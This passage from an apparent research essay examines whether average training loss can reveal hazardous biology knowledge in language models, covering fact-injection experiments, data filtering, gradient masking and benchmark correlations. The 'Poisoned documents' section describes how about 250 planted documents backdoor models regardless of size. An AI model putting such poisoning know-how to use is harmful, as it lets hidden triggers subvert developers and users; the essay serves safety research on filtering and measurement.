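The share also changes during training. Scientific papers supplied 23% of the tokens in the annealing mix, which O'Brien and colleagues chose partly so that their unfiltered model would do well on WMDP's biology questions. With the 0.5 cut-off, the filter removed roughly twice as large a share of documents in annealing as in the main phase. This made little difference to the share removed over the whole run, because annealing was only one eleventh of the tokens.

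Adding science late in training matters more for the average loss, which depends on a domain's share of the test sample. If a developer doubles the amount of proxy text in the training data, the model sees twice as much of it, but the test sample stays the same. The average loss is then no better a measure of what the model has learned about that domain, even though the model has had more chance to learn it.

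A page that ten websites have copied counts ten times towards the token share but contains only one page's worth of facts. The copies still matter because the model trains on the same text again with each one. O'Brien and colleagues used web data with duplicates removed, so their figures could be higher or lower than those for a raw crawl, depending on whether people copy proxy text less or more often than other pages.

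Their figures are also almost no guide to other languages, because both the web data and the classifier's training data were in English. The researchers suspect that translation exercises in the annealing data caused some of the false alarms. A multilingual training set could contain a larger or smaller share of proxy text, and an English keyword list would miss much of it.

### Hazards assembled from harmless pieces

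All of these counts assume that dangerous knowledge is contained in identifiable documents or passages. Rathi and Radford note that their classifier finds tokens related to a subject, whereas a developer would ideally remove the tokens that improve a dangerous capability. These can differ because some text improves a capability without containing any knowledge of the subject. A chemistry textbook, for example, could help a model understand a hazardous paper it sees later.

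If every such contribution counts, the relevant text has no clear boundary and could include much of science. O'Brien and colleagues, however, suspect that precise scientific facts come from a small subset of training documents, and the models they trained on filtered data learned much less of the knowledge that WMDP tests. Their view is more convincing for obscure facts than for general skills such as troubleshooting.

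### A defensible range

One way to compare the estimates is to calculate how much the average loss would fall if the domain loss fell by 0.5 nats. For web documents, the table uses the document share in place of the token share.

| Text | Estimated share | Basis | Fall in average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine in educational web text | About 9% | Classifier counts by Rathi and Radford | 0.045 |
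| Biology proxy text in English web data | About 1% | Stricter classifier count by O'Brien and colleagues | 0.005 |
| Expert-selected biology proxy papers | About 0.03% | Size of the WMDP collection | 0.00015 |
| Directly hazardous text | Probably below 0.01% | Judgement, with no public count | Below 0.00005 |

A broad subject such as medicine clearly affects the average loss. A fall of 0.045 nats is nearly as large as the one Chinchilla would get from ten times the compute. Using medicine as a proxy domain may therefore make hazardous knowledge look more visible in the average than it is.

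A reasonable range for biology proxy text is 0.03% to 1% of training tokens, with 8% as an unlikely upper limit. At 1%, the effect on average loss is about twice the seed noise that Ajroldi and colleagues measured in their small models, and equivalent to about 18% more compute at Chinchilla's size. A careful developer might notice that, but couldn't tell from the average that biology caused it. At 0.03%, the effect is far below the noise.

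The figure for directly hazardous text is the least certain. In a run of 550 billion tokens, 0.01% would be 55 million tokens, or nearly 9,000 papers of the average length in the WMDP collection. That seems like a lot of text that would directly help an attacker, so the true share is probably lower, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The share could be higher in a training set with more science, more languages or more material on cyberattacks.

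## Experiments that add rare material to training data

If hazardous text makes up less than 0.01% of a training set, there might be too little for a model to learn anything from it. Researchers can test this by adding a known amount of harmless, invented material to the training data, then checking what the model learned and how its loss changed. Because the material is invented, the model can't have learned it anywhere else.

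### Biographies seen 1 to 256 times

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained small models on biographies of invented people. Each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work in random order, using one of five sentence patterns for each fact. Lu and Zhang split the people into nine equal groups. Each biography appeared in training once in the first group, and the number of appearances doubled with each group, up to 256 in the ninth. Each appearance counted as one exposure.

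In one version of the experiment, the training data contained only biographies. In the other, Lu and Zhang mixed biographies of 20,000 people into educational web text, and the biographies made up 7.2% of the billion training tokens. Each person accounted for very little of that large share. The average person appeared about 57 times, which works out to about 63 tokens per biography. Someone who appeared 32 times therefore accounted for about 2,000 tokens, or 0.0002% of the total.

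After training, Lu and Zhang gave the models the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "studied at", and checked whether the top prediction was the right next token. In the web version, models rarely learned a fact from eight or fewer exposures. Recall rose from 20% to 80% as exposures increased from about 10 to 100.

### The exposure multiplier

Lu and Zhang used this setup to compare training in a standard 16-bit number format with training in NVFP4, a much coarser 4-bit format from Nvidia. Developers want to use 4-bit arithmetic because it is faster, and they usually judge it by whether the loss stays close to that of an ordinary run.

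Lu and Zhang found how many exposures the 16-bit and 4-bit models each needed to reach each level of recall from 20% to 80%. At each level, they divided the 4-bit model's number by the 16-bit model's. If the 16-bit model recalled half the facts after 20 exposures and the 4-bit model needed 30, the ratio at that level would be 1.5. The exposure multiplier is the geometric mean of these ratios.

| | Biographies only | Mixed into web text |
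|---|---|---|
| Increase in validation loss with 4-bit training | 0.5% | 2% |
| Exposure multiplier after the same number of training tokens | 1.32 | 1.52 |
| Exposure multiplier at the same validation loss | 1.25 | 1.22 |

The last row compares the 4-bit model with an earlier checkpoint of the 16-bit model that had the same loss. The multiplier was above 1 for all six seeds in both versions.

The gap between loss and recall was clearest when Lu and Zhang used 4-bit arithmetic only for the backward pass, the part of each training step that computes how to adjust the parameters. The model needed 1.13 times as many exposures to learn rare facts, while its loss rose by only about 0.1%. Adding random noise of similar size and shape to ordinary 16-bit training had nearly the same effect, so noisier updates are enough to slow this learning.

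Loss was also a poor guide to whether a fix had worked. In the biography-only version, an adaptation of Nvidia's published 4-bit recipe closed 60% of the loss gap but only 42% of the exposure gap, measured on a logarithmic scale.

### Why validation loss favours frequent facts

Lu and Zhang give a formula for this. Suppose a fraction q_n of the facts appear n times in training, and L(n) is the ordinary model's loss on the tokens that state a fact it has seen n times. If 4-bit training slows learning by a factor of m, then its loss after n exposures is L(n/m). If the validation text repeats each fact in proportion to its frequency in training, the loss on those tokens rises by

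ΔL = Σ n · q_n · [L(n/m) − L(n)] / Σ n · q_n

Lu and Zhang write the same formula using the logarithm of the number of exposures. The average loss weights each fact by how often it appears, so a fact seen 256 times counts 256 times as much as a fact seen once. With nine equal groups of facts, the most frequent group supplies half of the tokens that state facts, and the top two supply three quarters. But both models already know those facts, so the loss on them hardly changes.

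In the biography-only experiment, 4-bit training raised the loss by 0.67 to 0.85 nats on facts seen one to four times, and by at most 0.07 nats on facts seen 32 times or more. The average increase was 0.32 nats when every fact counted equally, but only 0.04 nats when facts were weighted by frequency. Including the fixed wording of the sentence patterns in the average diluted the increase further.

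In the web version, the validation text was ordinary web pages with none of the biographies, so the loss didn't measure recall of those facts at all. This setup is closer to a developer's situation, since a general test sample is unlikely to contain any particular obscure fact.

### A modest effect in small models

This study deserves limited weight. It is a preprint, and its models had about 12 million to 100 million parameters and trained on at most a billion tokens. The facts were invented, the test prompts reused a sentence pattern from training, and the 4-bit arithmetic was simulated. Lu and Zhang leave open whether the gap would grow or shrink in a production model.

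The effect is also modest, which counts against calling loss worthless. In the web version, the model with the higher loss was also worse at recalling facts, and comparing the models at equal loss reduced the extra exposures needed from 52% to 22%. When Lu and Zhang tested both models with 16-bit arithmetic, the figure at equal loss fell to 11%, with a margin of error that included zero. But this comparison used a 16-bit model that hadn't finished training, which probably understated the gap.

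Both models also trained on the same text. Models trained on different data could differ much more in what they know.

### Changing the data without moving the loss

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, retrained an open 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens, running ten experiments at once that together altered 1.8% of the tokens. The retrained model's validation loss followed almost the same curve as the original's. On 10,000 benchmark questions unrelated to the changes, the two models scored 55.15% and 55.51%.

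One of the ten experiments added 26 million tokens of text about fictional entities. This was 0.012% of the total, close to the 0.01% domain in the earlier arithmetic. Every 1,000 training steps, an algorithm tested the model on the facts in these texts and adjusted how often they appeared. By the end of training, the model correctly answered 25% of questions about them. Text of roughly this share can therefore teach a model new facts without a visible change in validation loss, at least when the frequency of those facts is adjusted during training.

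Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did something similar in *Hubble*, with models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They inserted 80 million tokens of biographies, book passages, test questions and other texts, repeating each text up to 256 times. The inserted text made up 0.08% of a 100-billion-token training set, or 0.016% of a 500-billion-token one, and didn't reduce the models' general abilities.

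After training on 16 copies of a biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens could fill in a missing detail almost perfectly if the prompt included most of the rest of the biography. It did much worse when the prompt gave only a name. At the average length of the inserted texts, 16 copies make up about 1,600 of the 100 billion tokens.

### How facts accumulate and fade

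An older study, *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024), helps explain why it takes several exposures by following the process step by step. The researchers resumed pretraining on partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and added passages about fictional entities to the data. Some passages appeared once, some ten times in identical form, and others ten times in different words, with 100 training steps between appearances.

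The probability the model gave the right answer jumped soon after each exposure, then fell as training continued on other text. If the next exposure came before the gain had disappeared, the new gain added to what remained. The decline followed a power law, fast at first and then slower. Identical copies produced bigger jumps than paraphrases, but the model also forgot them faster, and both ended up at a similar level.

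The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. But versions that had trained on more text didn't gain more per exposure than earlier versions. Chang, Park and colleagues suggest that more data helps mainly because the model sees more facts and sees them more often.

This explains two of the *Hubble* results. Wei and colleagues found that models memorized the inserted texts less when the same number of copies was spread further apart, in the 500-billion-token run. They also found that models that saw the texts only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end. Models that saw them only in the last quarter remembered more than models that saw them throughout. Two models trained on the same share of tokens from a domain can therefore differ in what they retain, just because of when the text appeared.

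Varying the wording of training material can also help a model learn it. According to *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found in 2024 that adding paraphrases raised a model's recall of biographical facts from 9.7% to 96.6%. The number of times a model sees a fact is therefore only a rough guide to how well it will learn that fact, and ten web pages that each explain something differently may teach a model more than ten copies of one page.

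### Critical mixing ratios

In some experiments, adding more of the rare material barely improves recall until it passes a critical share of the training data. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed biographies of 320,000 invented people into web text and trained models of 70 million parameters. The models recalled almost nothing when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the data, and recall began to climb steadily only above 30%. A 410-million-parameter model trained on four times as many people stayed near zero at 30% and reached 80% accuracy at 40%. Recall also jumped at a critical model size when the mix was held fixed.

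Longer training hardly helped. At a 20% share, the smaller model saw each biography about 3,000 times and still recalled almost nothing. (A 20% share sounds enormous, but split between 320,000 people it gives each of them less than 0.0001% of the text.)

Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A model that minimises its overall loss will use its capacity wherever that lowers the loss most. In a small model, general text wins. A larger model gets less benefit from devoting still more capacity to general text, and at some point storing the biographies becomes the better use. Their theory implies that a model learns a fact only if its frequency in the training data exceeds

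f_threshold ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

where M is model size and α describes how quickly loss on general text falls as models grow. The theory predicted an exponent of 1.28 and they measured about 1.15, which means that a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

Small models are unlikely to store rare facts. But once a model is large enough, it can suddenly learn a lot of rare material, with no warning from tests on smaller models.

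Token share alone is also a poor measure of how much a model learns from rare material. In one experiment, Wikipedia biographies made up 10% of the training data. Removing half of the biographies while keeping the 10% share meant the model saw each remaining one twice as often, and it learned four times as many facts.

Gu and colleagues expect the jumps to be less obvious in real data, because facts vary in difficulty and so have different thresholds. Lu and Zhang's recall curves also look more gradual, rising over a tenfold range of exposures. Sudden jumps and gradual curves are compatible if forgetting cancels each gain below some frequency but not above it.

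### Poisoned documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, reports the largest of these experiments, which used planted documents to teach models a hidden response to a trigger. The researchers trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, with more data for the larger models. The same 250 documents were about equally effective at every size. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, these documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, which would be about 420,000 tokens in the largest run.

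Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, limits the finding to simple, low-stakes behaviours. All 250 documents taught the same behaviour, so 250 documents on a technical subject wouldn't necessarily teach a model that subject.

Wei and colleagues found that a larger training set dilutes rare text, but they held model size fixed while increasing the data. Souly and colleagues increased both, which may explain the apparent conflict between their results. Under Gu and colleagues' formula, the threshold frequency falls by a factor of about 14 when a model grows tenfold. If the data also grows tenfold, the required number of exposures is about 0.7 times what it was, so it stays roughly constant. If only the data grows, the required number rises tenfold. Applying a formula for biographies to a planted behaviour is a stretch, but the results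 are consistent.

### Exposures for a domain at 0.01% of tokens

Suppose a domain contains 50,000 equally common facts, and each statement of a fact takes 100 tokens. One exposure to every fact then takes 5 million tokens. The table shows what happens as the total training data grows, both when the domain's text grows with it and when that text stays at 10 million tokens.

| Total training tokens | Exposures per fact if the domain stays at 0.01% | Exposures per fact if the domain stays at 10 million tokens | Share of a domain that stays at 10 million tokens |
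|---|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 2 | 2 | 0.01% |
| 1 trillion | 20 | 2 | 0.001% |
| 10 trillion | 200 | 2 | 0.0001% |

If the domain keeps its 0.01% share, the number of exposures rises from 2 to 200, but the domain's weight in the average loss doesn't change. Within that range of exposures, Lu and Zhang's small models went from recalling few facts to recalling most of them.

If the amount of domain text is fixed, making the training set 100 times larger adds no exposures and spaces the existing ones further apart. Whether the model learns anything then depends on its size, since larger models learn more from each exposure. The domain's effect on the average shrinks by a factor of 100. Real training sets probably fall between the two cases, because a bigger web crawl finds some new specialist text along with more copies of the old.

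Real facts vary in how often they appear. A textbook result might appear thousands of times and a laboratory detail only once, so enlarging the training set would let a model learn progressively rarer facts rather than the whole domain at once. Adding several copies of a specialist collection could teach it those rarer facts much faster.

### Facts and skills

Most of these experiments tested only recall, but a few also tested whether models gained skills. Wei and colleagues inserted questions and answers from several standard tests into training data. Their models began to memorise answers on some of these tests after a single copy, but with minor exceptions they got no better at unseen questions from the same tests, and on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, they got worse. The models also did poorly on memorised questions when the format changed.

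A small amount of relevant data can still teach a model a simple skill. Gu and colleagues replaced web documents that mentioned "slope" with worked examples of finding the slope between two points. Each example used four random coordinates from 0 to 99. This allows about 100 million possible questions, so memorised answers can't explain much of the models' success on new ones. The ability also appeared abruptly as the model or those examples' share of the data grew.

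In another of their ten experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced 0.09% of the training data with synthetic school-level maths problems. The model became much better at such problems, including some that needed more steps than any it had seen in training, while the validation loss still followed its usual curve. Model size mattered more than it did for facts. A model with 179 million parameters could answer some of the questions about fictional entities but didn't learn to solve the maths problems, which took at least 546 million parameters. The maths problems also made up nine times as much of the training data as a 0.01% domain would, and they were all clean examples of one kind of problem, so the training signal was far more concentrated than scattered web pages would provide.

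## Experiments that remove a domain from training data

Adding rare text to the training data can teach a model new facts while hardly changing its validation loss. Researchers can also test the reverse by removing a subject from the data, training a new model and checking whether it gets worse at anything else. If it doesn't, general measures couldn't have shown that the original data included the subject.

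This also checks the assumption in the earlier arithmetic that learning a domain leaves the loss on other text alone.

### Biology in a 6.9-billion-parameter model

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models that differed only in their data. Each had the same architecture, with 6.9 billion parameters, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. For the filtered models, the researchers repeated a little of the remaining text to reach that token count. In one version, they also replaced the documents removed from the annealing phase with others that the keyword list had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science similar.

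WMDP's biology questions can often be guessed without knowing the biology. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models scored between 50% and 55% when shown only the answer choices. O'Brien and colleagues dropped the 405 questions that all three models had guessed correctly, leaving 868. They also made a fill-in version with 1,076 questions, in which the model isn't shown the four options together. They measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

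| Test | No filter | Keyword filter throughout | Keyword filter, with classifier review in annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, multiple choice | 42.97% | 35.37% | 33.99% |
| Biology, fill-in | 36.34% | 24.44% | 26.77% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 44.92% | 43.21% | 44.82% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.44% | 75.73% | 76.88% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.08% | 47.29% | 54.05% |
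| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 55.75% | 55.90% | 55.78% |
| Average of the four general tests | 56.05% | 55.53% | 57.88% |

Random guessing gives an average score of 25% on both biology tests. With 1,076 questions, a guesser's score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so neither filtered model did detectably better than guessing on the fill-in version. The general average fell by half a point for one filtered model and rose by almost two points for the other.

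The rise comes mostly from LAMBADA and probably has little to do with biology. O'Brien and colleagues report the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score as 47.08% in one comparison and 51.87% in another. Benchmarks this noisy can rule out serious damage to general ability, but they can't detect spillover as small as the 0.00005 nats in the earlier example.

The filtered models kept at least half of the unfiltered model's margin over chance on the multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for answering such questions, though some biology may also have slipped through the filter. To check whether the filtered models scored lower only because they were unfamiliar with the format, the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice examples. Both improved by about two points on the biology questions, so the gap remained.

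The argument about timing depends on pairs of models like these, which have similar general scores but differ in their knowledge of one subject. An evaluator who saw only the general scores couldn't have told which model had learned the biology. Comparing average loss rather than benchmark scores would be even more direct.

### Later training on the removed subject

A low score can mean that a model lacks some knowledge or that it has the knowledge but doesn't show it. Training the model further on the subject can distinguish the two, because hidden knowledge tends to come back quickly.

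O'Brien and colleagues trained their models for 10,000 more steps on the WMDP team's biology papers, 305 million tokens in all. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models with only post-training safeguards. Even extra training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged.

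This is good evidence that the filtered models lacked the knowledge, but it doesn't show that they would be hard to teach. The models went through the papers twice, so they saw a detail that appeared in only one paper two times, and Lu and Zhang's small models rarely learned a fact from eight or fewer exposures. O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens isn't very much, and that anyone able to run 100 steps of training could probably run thousands. They think an attacker would find it harder to get good data.

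### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

Filtering did little to stop models from using biology supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts from the WMDP papers, then tested each model with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Both filtered and unfiltered models did well when given the abstract.

Models with circuit breaking did badly even when the prompt contained the answer, so circuit breaking complements data filtering. But no combination of these safeguards worked when the researchers first trained a model on the biology papers and then gave it the abstract.

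The open-book result supports only limited conclusions, because the questions mainly tested reading comprehension. They were meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. It is harder to find the right document, judge whether it is reliable and combine it with others. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that a person who can give a model search tools could use those tools directly, so the model might add little.

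Still, the result limits what a measure of stored knowledge can show. A model that does badly on a closed-book test and has a high loss on hazardous text might help someone who already has the documents. Average loss might be the more informative measure in that case, since reading comprehension is a general skill.

### Filtering medicine by document and by token

Rathi and Radford asked how the effect of filtering changes as models grow. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web text, with medicine as the proxy domain, and tried three ways of removing it.

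- Document filtering drops every page that a classifier labels as medical.
- Loss masking keeps the page and lets the model read the medical tokens, but the model isn't trained to predict them.
- Token removal also replaces the medical tokens with a placeholder, so the model never reads them.

Each model trained on enough data for its size under the Chinchilla rule, so larger models trained on more text. At 1.8 billion parameters, all the filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States.

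Another language model graded the models' written answers to common health questions. It judged answers from models trained with token-level filtering to be at least ten times less correct than the unfiltered model's. Asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the token-removal model described a cold as a lack of heat, usually below 10°C. Document filtering reduced correctness less. On general requests, the filtered models wrote about as well as the unfiltered one.

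### Loss-matched compute

When exam scores are near chance, they can't show how much more effective one filter is than another. Rathi and Radford therefore compared models by loss-matched compute, an estimate of the compute an ordinary training run would need to reach the same domain loss.

1. Train unfiltered models at several sizes and plot each one's loss on medical articles against its training compute, with both axes on logarithmic scales. Straight lines between the points give the baseline curve.
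2. Train a filtered model with compute C_f and measure its loss on the same articles.
3. Find the compute C_b at which the baseline curve reaches that loss.

The slowdown is C_f / C_b, where C_b is the loss-matched compute. For the largest models, it was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal.

These factors are easier to picture as model sizes. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the 1.8-billion-parameter model used about 4 × 10^20 FLOP. Dividing that by 30 gives enough compute to train an ordinary model of roughly 330 million parameters, and dividing it by 7,000 gives enough for one of about 22 million. The 22-million-parameter model is smaller than any in the main series, so the factor of 7,000 is less certain than the factor of 30 for document filtering.

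Large slowdowns correspond to much smaller differences in loss, because loss falls slowly with compute. If medical loss followed Kaplan and colleagues' law for general text, 7,000 times less compute would raise it by about 56%, and 30 times less by about 19%. The real figures depend on how quickly loss on medical text falls with compute.

The slowdown also grew with model size for both kinds of filtering. Extra compute helped the unfiltered models learn medicine more than it helped the filtered ones. Document filtering was weaker because much medical text appears on pages that aren't mainly about medicine, so it stayed in the training data and the models learned from it.

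Even small amounts of leftover text seem to weaken filtering a lot. When Rathi and Radford started filtering 40% of the way through training, the slowdown was about ten times smaller than when they filtered from the start. Deliberately mislabelling some tokens had a similar effect, and the first few errors weakened the filtering most.

### Effects on biology

Because medicine overlaps with biology, removing medical data should hurt performance in biology more than in other nonmedical subjects. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on MMLU's biology questions but showed no effect on scores in other sciences or the humanities.

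Rathi and Radford also trained 521-million-parameter models with 3% to 50% of tokens filtered out, then measured loss on biology papers. Stricter filtering raised the loss on medicine but also on biology. Filtering by token gave a lower biology loss for any given medical loss.

So spillover between neighbouring subjects does occur, though it was small in this case. Some of it depends on the researchers' definition of medicine, which included subjects such as virology that a biologist might reasonably call biology.

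Spillover from hazardous text should be smaller still, because there is much less of it. Medical tokens in pages labelled as medical made up about 9% of the training text, and other pages contained more medical tokens. A filter that removed only 0.01% of the text would leave nearly all the neighbouring biology in place, and the model could learn the subject from that.

### How visible the removal would be in average loss

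Medicine is separable from most other subjects, but any developer would still notice its absence in the average loss. Suppose an ordinary model's loss on medical text is 2.5 nats, and removing medicine raises it by 56%, or 1.4 nats. Even counting only the 9% of tokens from medical pages, the average loss over the original mix of text would rise by about 0.13 nats. That is more than twice the reduction Chinchilla would get from ten times the compute.

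If the same 1.4-nat increase applied to a domain with a 0.01% share, the average would rise by 0.00014 nats, about a nineteenth of the seed noise that Ajroldi and colleagues measured. The experiments support the assumption that removing one subject has little effect on others, but its absence would go unnoticed in the average only if the subject were rare.

### Confining a subject to removable parameters

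Filtering depends on finding the relevant text, and even good classifiers miss some. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) tests Selective Gradient Masking, a method that keeps the text but controls where the model stores what it learns from it. The method builds on an earlier technique, gradient routing.

Before training, the researchers reserve a small share of the parameters in every layer for the subject they want to remove. A classifier labels each piece of text, and the label determines which parameters the text updates. Text on the subject updates only the reserved parameters. For text that is clearly on other subjects, the researchers switch the reserved parameters off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Text that the classifier is unsure about updates all the parameters. When training ends, the researchers set the reserved parameters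 to zero.

Shilov and colleagues tested Selective Gradient Masking on a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They compared it with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. For any given loss on other subjects, Selective Gradient Masking left the model with a higher loss on biology than either filter did. It also needed about 6% more compute to reach the same general loss.

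Shilov and colleagues found that the loss on individual tokens had risen broadly across biology text. They checked individual tokens because a few very bad predictions could make the average loss high even if the model had kept most of its biology knowledge.

The method seems to work because it tolerates labelling mistakes better than filtering does. If a filter misses a biology article, the whole model learns from it. In a separate test on children's stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model. Missing even a few Spanish stories made filtering much less effective, while masking became less effective more slowly. With masking, unlabelled Spanish text still mostly updated the reserved parameters. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the model as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters, though all of these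 models are tiny.

They also measured how much biology text it took to bring each Wikipedia model back to the ordinary model's loss.

| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 92 million |

RMU, which Li and colleagues published with WMDP, is an unlearning method applied after training. Rathi and Radford also found it easier to reverse than token removal. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model treated with RMU needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to recover.

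Masking could also allow a cleaner test of how a domain affects average loss. Comparing a filtered and an unfiltered model takes two training runs, and seed noise could hide the effect of a rare domain. With masking, a researcher could measure one model's average loss before and after setting the reserved parameters to zero. Both measurements would come from the same seed, though the difference would also include any damage to other subjects.

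Two papers from October 2026 develop the idea further. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* applies it to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks, called experts. The method starts from a model that already has hazardous knowledge, so developers could use it without repeating pretraining. It freezes the shared parts, trains a removable group of experts on the hazardous material, and trains the original experts to manage general text without that group. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts should then fade.

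*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports the largest models so far, with 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning, compared with at most 5 billion in earlier work. But the paper deals with unwanted behaviour and adds removable parts to a model after pretraining, so it gives little evidence on whether the knowledge a large model learns during pretraining can be confined in the same way.

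### Small models and question sets

All the pretraining experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones. The unfiltered model in O'Brien and colleagues' study answered 52.79% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 72.43% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model of similar size with much more training. On the fill-in questions, the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so there wasn't much knowledge for filtering to remove.

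Filtering may also get harder at larger scales. Rathi and Radford found that it became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models can learn from the few samples the filter misses. Gu and colleagues' results imply that larger models can learn rarer facts, which makes such a reversal more plausible.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests. They examined a 1.7-billion-parameter model that another team had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. It resisted later harmful training only slightly better than a counterpart trained on unfiltered data, and it was easier to manipulate with examples in the prompt.

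Filtering may or may not reduce practical skill, which requires both specific facts that a filter might remove and troubleshooting that a model could learn from ordinary text. The biology and medical tests measured whether models could recall or explain information. None of these experiments had people attempt a practical task with filtered and unfiltered models, so how filtering affects uplift is still unknown.

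## Whether dangerous skills depend on general ability

The filtering experiments mostly tested knowledge, but the main objection to the argument about average loss concerns skill. If a dangerous skill is mostly general reasoning applied to a little specialist knowledge, then average loss tracks most of that skill, and the small share of hazardous text in the training tokens matters much less than the arithmetic suggests.

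### Splitting a skill into reasoning and knowledge

*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) contains a formal version of this split. It arranges skills in levels, and a model acquires a skill only when it has learned all prerequisite skills one level down and at least one concept associated with the new skill. The prerequisites could be general while the concept is obscure.

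A simplified case shows where the disagreement lies. Suppose a model succeeds at a task exactly when it reasons correctly (probability R) and knows the necessary facts (probability K). If the two are independent, it succeeds with probability R × K.

If K is 0.9, improving reasoning (R) from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the success rate from 45% to 81%. If K is 0.05, the same improvement raises it only from 2.5% to 4.5%, whereas leaving R at 0.5 and supplying the facts, so that K rises to 0.9, raises it to 45%. So general ability could make up most of a skill without being what limits the model. The objection holds for skills whose factual side most large models already know, but not for those limited by a few rare facts.

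### Correlations across models

Models that do well in general also tend to do well on tests of hazardous knowledge. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured this for 26 chat models. It combined each model's scores on 12 ordinary benchmarks, including MMLU, into a general capabilities score, with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71%). It then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking by WMDP accuracy, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relationship.

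| WMDP subject | Correlation with general capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 |

Ren and colleagues print these correlations as negative numbers because they count a low WMDP score as safer. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 0.815 between the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American school exams that test much the same thing. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, correlated at 0.777 with the capabilities score. Among these models, a hazard test therefore tracked general capability about as closely as an ordinary science test did.

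Newer work supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a member of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio says that trends in other domains seem to line up with trends in biology.

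These correlations are real, but I hesitate to treat them as evidence that hazardous skills depend on reasoning, because WMDP tests knowledge. A model trained with more compute has probably been exposed to rare biology facts more often and had a better chance of retaining them. That alone would make WMDP scores rise with general scores.

The range of models also affects the correlations. Ren and colleagues' set ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Llama 3 70B. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises correlations.

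Correlations from a few dozen models can also be unstable. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety tests for AI agents, found that one measure's correlation with MMLU fell from 0.85 to 0.16 when the sample grew from 9 to 20 models. Those tests measure behaviour rather than hazardous knowledge, so the result doesn't directly undermine the WMDP figures.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

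A better test of the objection would use problems that a model can't solve by recalling a paper. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) with roughly that aim. It has 322 questions, some with images, about troubleshooting virology experiments, and it excludes overtly hazardous material. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains that troubleshooting draws on tacit knowledge, which people pick up in lab meetings and hallway conversations rather than from textbooks.

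*AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a 2025 summary of the test results, reports that virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. On the questions each expert had answered, o3 beat 94% of the experts. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%. It outperformed every expert who had taken the test, as Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done.

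*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* followed 27 models over three years and found that the top score on VCT's text-only questions more than quadrupled.

This is better evidence for dependence on general ability than the WMDP correlations. If the knowledge is missing from textbooks, the models probably answered the questions by combining published biology with a general ability to diagnose problems. But experts may underestimate how much of their tacit knowledge people have written down in places like thesis appendices and forum threads. In that case, larger models may just have trained on more of it, and VCT scores can't separate the two explanations.

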